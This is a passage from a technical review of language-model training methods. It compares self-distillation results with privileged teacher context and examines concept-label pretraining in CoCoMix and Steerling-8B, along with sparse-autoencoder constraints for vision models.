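| *Before training* | | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Thinking | Correct | 33.1% | 65.0% |
| Thinking | None | 44.6% | 65.3% |
| Thinking | Another problem's | 33.2% | 65.1% |
| Direct | Correct | 19.5% | 64.6% |
| Direct | None | 20.4% | 64.5% |
| Direct | Another problem's | 19.1% | 64.9% |

In direct mode, almost all of the improvement came from the teacher's mode, and showing the teacher the correct solution helped no more than showing it an unrelated one. In thinking mode, every version gained about the same small amount. The direct-mode teacher without a solution starts out nearly identical to the student, so the student can learn almost nothing from it. Its gain of 1.4 points may come largely from selecting the best checkpoint, which would also explain much of the original recipe's 1.9-point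 gain.

### Unrelated solutions, bare answers and hints

Two studies from August 2026 gave the teacher solutions to other problems. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) stated in the teacher's prompt that the example came from a different problem. For Qwen3-4B, both teacher and student ran in direct mode. The table averages accuracy over the same three competitions.

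| What the teacher sees besides the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| *Before training* | 18.7% |
| Nothing | 0.8% |
| The correct answer | 15.3% |
| The correct solution | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other maths problems | 26.1% |
| The same algebra solution every time | 28.5% |
| That algebra solution with an error in it | 29.6% |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |

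One flawed algebra solution, repeated throughout training, thus helped the student more than the correct solution to each problem. The choice of text still matters, since the physics solutions and the trivial sum made the student worse. Each row comes from a single training run. In the second row, the teacher had the same information and mode as the student, so it should have left the student almost unchanged, yet accuracy fell to nearly zero. Some of the difference between the rows may therefore reflect how well each context kept an unstable training process from collapsing.

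*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) also found that unrelated solutions worked better than correct ones with a direct-mode teacher. Training on maths problems raised Qwen3-8B's average score in direct mode from 35.6 to 59.5 percent when the teacher was given correct solutions, and to 67.6 percent when it was given unrelated ones. With a thinking-mode teacher, the model reached 59.4 percent with the correct solution and 60.3 percent with none. The solution helped smaller models on several maths competitions, but it lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's scores on all three science tests.

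The large gains from direct-mode teachers conflict with the results of Adhinarta and colleagues, who found almost none in direct-mode tests. One possible reason is that Shrestha and Tessier set the cap to 0.0000001 for these teachers. At that level, nearly every term that would pull the student towards the teacher is constant, so the formula as written pushes the student away. At two of the three model sizes, the student's predictions did not move in the direction that seeing the solution had moved the teacher's. The gains are therefore real but poor evidence that the teacher's guidance was good.

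Zhang and colleagues, who used a thinking-mode teacher, found that replacing a solution with one of the same length from another problem lowered scores by about 2 points. So the studies disagree about unrelated solutions. Their results for bare answers are easier to reconcile when we account for the modes. With a thinking-mode teacher and a direct-mode student, the answer alone worked about as well as a full solution in Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3 experiments. When the modes matched, the answer alone hurt performance in Ichihara and colleagues' experiment and, on average, in Li and colleagues' tests of five models. In Li and colleagues' tests, with attempts of up to 256 tokens, accuracy changed by +0.9 points with the full solution, −0.7 with an unrelated one and −3.7 with only the answer.

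Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, tried giving the teacher short hints that omit both the answer and the steps. A hint could name a strategy, describe how to view the problem, or give only the problem's category. Hints averaged 18 to 39 tokens, compared with 657 for a solution. At best checkpoints, the best type of hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.6 for Qwen3-8B, but the solution was slightly better for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Averaged over all checkpoints and three seeds, two hint types still beat the solution by about 1 point for the 4B model and half a point for the 8B model. The study compared hints with full solutions, so it doesn't establish that hints are better than no privileged information.

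Across the studies, showing the teacher more of the solution does not reliably help. When Li and colleagues added a full reasoning trace to the solution, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell from 35.3 to 30.8 percent. Like Tian and colleagues, they also found that a larger initial difference between teacher and student does not predict a better student.

### Gains on problems the model has already seen

A related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), shows its teacher a successful attempt by the same model, along with error messages from failed tests. Its reported gains in programming were measured on problems also used for training. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. SDPO learned faster than GRPO at first on the training problems. On the new problems, however, SDPO lowered three models' scores by 0.5 to 9.9 points over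 200 steps, while GRPO raised them by 2.6 to 4.9 points.

They also found that, on maths, the gradients of all 24 versions of self-distillation they tried with Qwen3 had a negative cosine with the gradient that would raise reward on new problems, so a small training step should make the student worse. Many of these students improved anyway. The cosine describes only the first small step, and they measured it in direct mode, while a student can gain by gradually changing how it answers. Applying the cosine rule for auxiliary losses would have ruled out a teacher that helped over a whole training run.

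### What explains the gains and losses

The best-tested explanation is transfer between the two modes. Both modes use the same weights, so a thinking-mode teacher can bring its long style of reasoning into the student's direct answers. Adhinarta and colleagues tested this by changing only the teacher's mode. Averaged over what the teacher was shown, turning thinking on raised direct-mode accuracy by 8 to 29 points, depending on the model's size. The students' answers became about three to six times longer, and up to 70 percent contained a stray end-of-thinking marker. Li and colleagues made the opposite change and found that a direct-mode teacher shortened a thinking-mode student's answers by 26 percent and lowered its accuracy by 17 points.

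This explains the direct-mode results well, but not the small gains in thinking mode, which Adhinarta and colleagues also obtained from direct-mode teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training also makes existing abilities easier to use in thinking mode. The largest gains in their Qwen3 experiment were on problems that the original model never solved directly but solved 62 percent of the time with thinking. Shrestha and Tessier found that the student's predictions moved towards those of the original model's thinking mode, but teachers given unrelated problems aligned with that mode about as much. They caution that alignment alone does not prove that mode transfer caused the gains.

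Training on long attempts might reduce accuracy because it suppresses self-correction. A teacher that sees the solution is unlikely to write "wait" or "check", so the student may learn to stop reconsidering its work. Kaur and colleagues proposed this explanation for thinking models. Zhang and colleagues found that their teachers did discourage such words in both short and long attempts, but only training on long attempts reduced accuracy. When they removed or reduced the training loss at those words in short attempts, the student used them about as often as before, and accuracy did not improve. This is evidence against a simple version of the explanation, but they did not test the change on long attempts, where accuracy had fallen. Tian and colleagues' hints did not consistently increase backtracking either.

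The teacher's advice may also depend on information the student can't infer. A teacher that sees "14" in the solution can favour that number before the student has derived it, so the student can only learn to guess, much as it would from a teacher that sees the tiger. Shrestha and Tessier cite earlier work that raises this concern. Ichihara and colleagues describe Purified OPSD, which tries to estimate and suppress this part of the advice using an extra teacher that sees only the reference solution.

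The controls test the idea only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues cut full traces short, which removed the final answer and the later reasoning. Accuracy barely changed in thinking mode but rose by about 8 to 11 points in direct mode. That would fit a student learning poorly from guidance it couldn't reproduce, but the cut also made the teacher's text much shorter, and Ichihara and colleagues found that length can matter even when the solution belongs to another problem.

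## Pretraining language models on concept labels

The language models in the previous experiments had learned most of what they knew in pretraining, before the extra supervision began. In pretraining, a model reads billions of words of ordinary text and predicts each next token. Developers can also train it to predict what each passage is about, even though the text has no reasoning steps to label. CoCoMix, a method from Meta, takes the concepts it predicts from inside another language model. Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs, uses a library of named concepts.

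### Concepts from a smaller model

Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, took their concepts from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Its encoder E turns GPT-2's internal state h at one token into 32,768 feature values and keeps the 32 largest. Its decoder D then tries to rebuild the state from those:

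c = Top32(E(h))
loss = ‖h − D(c)‖²

Because so few features are available at a time, each has to capture a common pattern in the text. Some of these patterns match ideas people recognise, such as website addresses.

Training a new model with these features takes three steps:

1. GPT-2 reads the training text. At each token, every feature gets a score, its value multiplied by the gradient of GPT-2's loss on the next token. This estimates how much the feature affects the prediction. The four features with the highest scores become the labels.
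2. Partway through the new model, an extra output predicts these labels from the model's own internal state.
3. The new model compresses its strongest predictions into a single vector and inserts it into the sequence after the token's own vector. The remaining layers process both.

The loss is

−log p(next token) + 0.1 · ¼ Σ −log q(i)

where the sum runs over the four labels and q(i) is the probability the new model gives to feature i. Without the third step, this would be an ordinary auxiliary loss. With it, later layers can use the predicted concepts directly, but they still receive the original vector too, so the design resembles a concept bottleneck with a large side channel.

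### Fewer tokens but more computation

In the largest experiment, Tack and colleagues trained models with 1.38 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. The CoCoMix model matched the ordinary model's performance on held-out text with 21.5 percent fewer training tokens, or about 43 billion fewer.

The two models had the same number of active parameters, but CoCoMix uses more computation per token. The new vectors enter after layer 6 of 24, so the other 18 layers have to process two vectors for every token. That makes 6 + 2 · 18 = 42 layer passes instead of 24, or 1.75 times as many. With 78.5 percent of the tokens, the total is

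0.785 · 1.75 ≈ 1.37

By this estimate, CoCoMix needed about 37 percent more computation to reach the same performance. The estimate leaves out smaller factors, such as the computation used to run GPT-2 over the text and the slightly wider layers of the ordinary model. The finished model must also process the extra vectors whenever it generates text. The method therefore makes most sense for a developer who is short of text and has computing power to spare.

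Part of the gain could also come from the extra computation that the inserted vectors allow. Tack and colleagues tested this at 69 million parameters by inserting learned "pause" vectors, which carry no concept predictions, at the same layer. CoCoMix still did better, so at that size the concepts contributed something beyond the extra computation.

### Distillation and the ablations

The table compares CoCoMix with ordinary training and with distillation from GPT-2, all after 20 billion training tokens. The first figure is perplexity, averaged over three collections of text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The second figure is average accuracy on five benchmarks.

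| Parameters | Ordinary training | Distillation | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 61.8, 42.7% | 58.5, 42.8% | 58.2, 42.9% |
| 386 million | 24.2, 46.8% | 23.4, 47.0% | 21.4, 47.5% |
| 1.38 billion | 18.6, 48.7% | 18.5, 49.1% | 18.1, 49.7% |

For the smallest model, which is smaller than GPT-2, CoCoMix and distillation performed almost equally well. CoCoMix had a clearer advantage when the student was larger than its teacher. In longer comparisons, distilled models fell behind ordinary ones partway through training, probably because they were still being trained to match a teacher they already outperformed. A CoCoMix model can ignore features that don't help, and the 386-million-parameter model gave almost no weight to 5.8 percent of its features. But its large improvement in perplexity comes mostly from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where perplexity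 fell from 26.3 to 19.3. On the other two datasets, it fell by less than 1.

The ablations used the 69-million-parameter model. Predicting the concepts without inserting them helped a little, inserting vectors without the concept loss did almost nothing, and doing both worked best. Choosing labels by their effect on GPT-2's prediction, rather than by how active they were, improved sample efficiency by 17.5 percent.

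In another ablation, the new model had to predict GPT-2's whole internal state instead of its sparse features. Performance got worse, although the state contains all the information in the features. This doesn't establish that a variable has to be readable, because the ablation also replaced a classification loss with a distance loss and didn't include sparse features that nobody can interpret.

It isn't clear how many of the 32,768 features people can interpret. Tack and colleagues name six in their demonstrations: website addresses, dates, dollars, phones, politics or law, and an aggressive tone. Amplifying the website feature made the model recommend Ticketmaster.com for buying tickets. Amplifying the phone feature with a different prompt produced a passage about relational databases that didn't mention phones. CoCoMix doesn't need names for its features, so its gains are only weak evidence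 that human-meaningful variables help.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) distrust features found by sparse autoencoders because different random starts produce different features. They also cite a 2026 study in which random autoencoders matched trained ones at detecting concepts and editing a model's behaviour. They therefore chose the concepts for Steerling-8B first, then trained the model to use them.

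A language model attached about 500 million descriptive tags to 44 million short passages. Madsen and colleagues grouped similar tags, had the language model name each group and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to passages and used it to label the training text of about 1.5 trillion tokens.

This labelling was cheap compared with paying people to do it. The smaller model has 0.6 billion parameters and uses about two operations per parameter to read a token, so labelling 1.5 trillion tokens took roughly 2 · 0.6 billion · 1.5 trillion = 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. That is about 2 percent of the 7.6 × 10²² operations used to train Steerling-8B.

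The labels are noisy. An automated judge gave them an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the passage). Madsen and colleagues also showed people only the most typical words for each of 100 concepts, and in 55 percent of responses, the person thought the words formed a recognisable concept. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated the machine's names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. Most of the names therefore seem reasonable, though the evidence covers a tiny part of the library.

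### The concept module and its remainder

Just before a language model predicts a token, it has an internal state h. Steerling's concept module splits this into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The named part, k, is a sum of learned vectors, one per named concept, each multiplied by the estimated probability that the concept is present. The second part, u, does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model develops for itself. The remainder, ε, is whatever the first two leave out. The model's output layer is linear, so the score for any token y splits in the same way:

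score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

where W_y is the output layer's weight vector for y. This makes it possible to calculate exactly how much each concept added to the score.

The labels apply to whole passages, but the model estimates concepts token by token. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that a concept appears at least once, 1 − Π(1 − p_t), where p_t is the estimate at token t. For example, three tokens with estimates of 0.2 each give 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49. Two further losses train the unnamed part to capture what the named concepts miss without duplicating them. For much of training, the true labels often replaced the model's estimates to guard against leakage.

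The module doesn't restrict the information that reaches the output, although Madsen and colleagues call it a bottleneck. The remainder, ε, supplies whatever part of h the concepts miss, so the output layer receives the same h as it would without the module, except when dropout removes part of ε during training. When they took ε out of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, its loss on text rose substantially. Its accuracy at choosing the right ending for a passage levelled off at about 31 percent, compared with 36 percent with ε and 25 percent for guessing. The model without ε still had its unnamed concepts. With the full module, adding named concepts reduced performance only slightly, but the model could still bypass them.

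### Scaling with and without the module

The best evidence on cost comes from paired experiments. Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, and diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens in blocks of 64. They trained both types with and without the module on the same text, using the same optimizer and schedule, and they counted the module's computation. For each of four compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest loss that budget could buy. They then fitted two formulas:

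lowest loss at budget C = a · C^α
loss = L∞ + A/P^p + B/D^q

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens. The table gives the estimates with their 90 percent intervals.

| Model | α | L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
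| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module adds a small, fixed offset to the loss at every budget. They plot the losses but don't list the offsets. Guide Labs' web summary of the work, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes the lines with and without the module as parallel. An earlier Guide Labs post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, calls interpretability a "fixed tax".

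The exponents don't quite fit that description. For autoregressive models, the ratio of the loss with the module to the loss without it scales as C^(−0.010), so it falls by 2.3 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. For diffusion models, it falls by 4.3 percent. At a loss of 3, these are changes of about 0.07 and 0.13. If the trend continued, the module would eventually improve the model.

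Madsen and colleagues also give a simpler explanation for the steeper improvement with scale. The concept library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model and only 4 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model. Small models with the module do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. The estimates of L∞ are no more convincing, because a drop from 1.86 to 1.19 would mean giving the right token almost twice the probability on average, and the intervals overlap in both pairs.

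For Steerling-8B, the first formula predicted a loss of 2.25 and the second 2.61, while the actual loss was 2.72. The second formula did well, considering that Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest runs in the fit. But Guide Labs didn't train an 8-billion-parameter model without the module, so this result doesn't show how much the module raised the loss at that size. The paired comparisons reach only about 10²⁰ operations, and within that range they show no sign that the module raises the loss more as compute grows.

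Guide Labs sells interpretable models and so has a commercial interest in these findings. It released Steerling-8B without the training code, which makes the experiments harder for others to repeat.

### How much the named concepts do

According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, over 84 percent of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module, and the later technical report gives 87.6 percent. Both figures combine named and unnamed concepts. In an ablation, using more parameters for the unnamed concepts raised the module's share from about 80 to 90 percent, so a high share doesn't show that the named concepts matter much.

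The concept loss is also hard to interpret because it averages over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In validation, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. At that rate, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. To the nearest thousandth, this equals Steerling-8B's loss of 0.002.

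A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The module's design partly addresses this, since every named concept enters the sum that produces the output. But Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the exact sum doesn't rule out leakage.

They also tested whether adding a concept's vector to the model's internal states makes it write about that concept. After pretraining, roughly a third of the concepts, generally rarer ones, never became active no matter how strongly they added the vector. They then trained the model to respond to such changes, and its combined score for expressing the concept and writing well rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Naming the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 before this training.

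In Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), some measures of readability improved with scale. Larger models separated named from unnamed concepts more cleanly, and models trained on more text had concept vectors that better matched the concepts' names. An automated judge rated that match 3.77 out of 5 for Steerling-8B.

### The gap to other companies' models

Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling-8B with models of similar size that, by their account, used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The table gives average benchmark scores, with a different set of tests for each column.

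| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11 percent below the 57.8 average of the six other base models, close to the 10 percent gap that Madsen and colleagues report. After instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, the gap to the average of the other five models grows to 26 percent. The two base models that Steerling-8B beats seem to have had similar compute budgets, since Madsen and colleagues say it outperforms models with comparable compute.

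These comparisons don't show how much the concept module reduces performance, because the models also differ in their data and design. LLaDA, the closest match because it is also a diffusion model, scored 10 points higher but used more compute. Steerling-8B also had weaknesses unrelated to its concepts. Its pretraining text contained little maths or code, and its training schedule masked too much of the text, which hurt its general knowledge. A short second stage with better data and several changes to the training raised its score on grade-school maths from 14 to 44 percent.

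### Sparse features as a constraint on images

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a similar constraint to models that answer questions about images. They trained only the layer that converts image features into vectors for a frozen language model. To the usual loss on the answer, they added a penalty for image vectors that a sparse autoencoder, trained on text, could not reconstruct:

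‖SAE(e) − e‖²

where e is the vector for one patch of the image. The layer has to express the image in features that already have text labels, but nobody has to label the images. On average, the strongest features matched something in the image more than three times as often as without the penalty.

The effect on benchmarks depended on the model. The smallest, Gemma-2-2B, generally did slightly worse, while LLaMA-3.1-8B improved on most tests with all three image encoders. With Gemma-2-9B, performance held up with one encoder and fell with the other two, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Kravets and colleagues chose how many layers to constrain by weighing performance against interpretability, and a stricter constraint might have hurt performance more.
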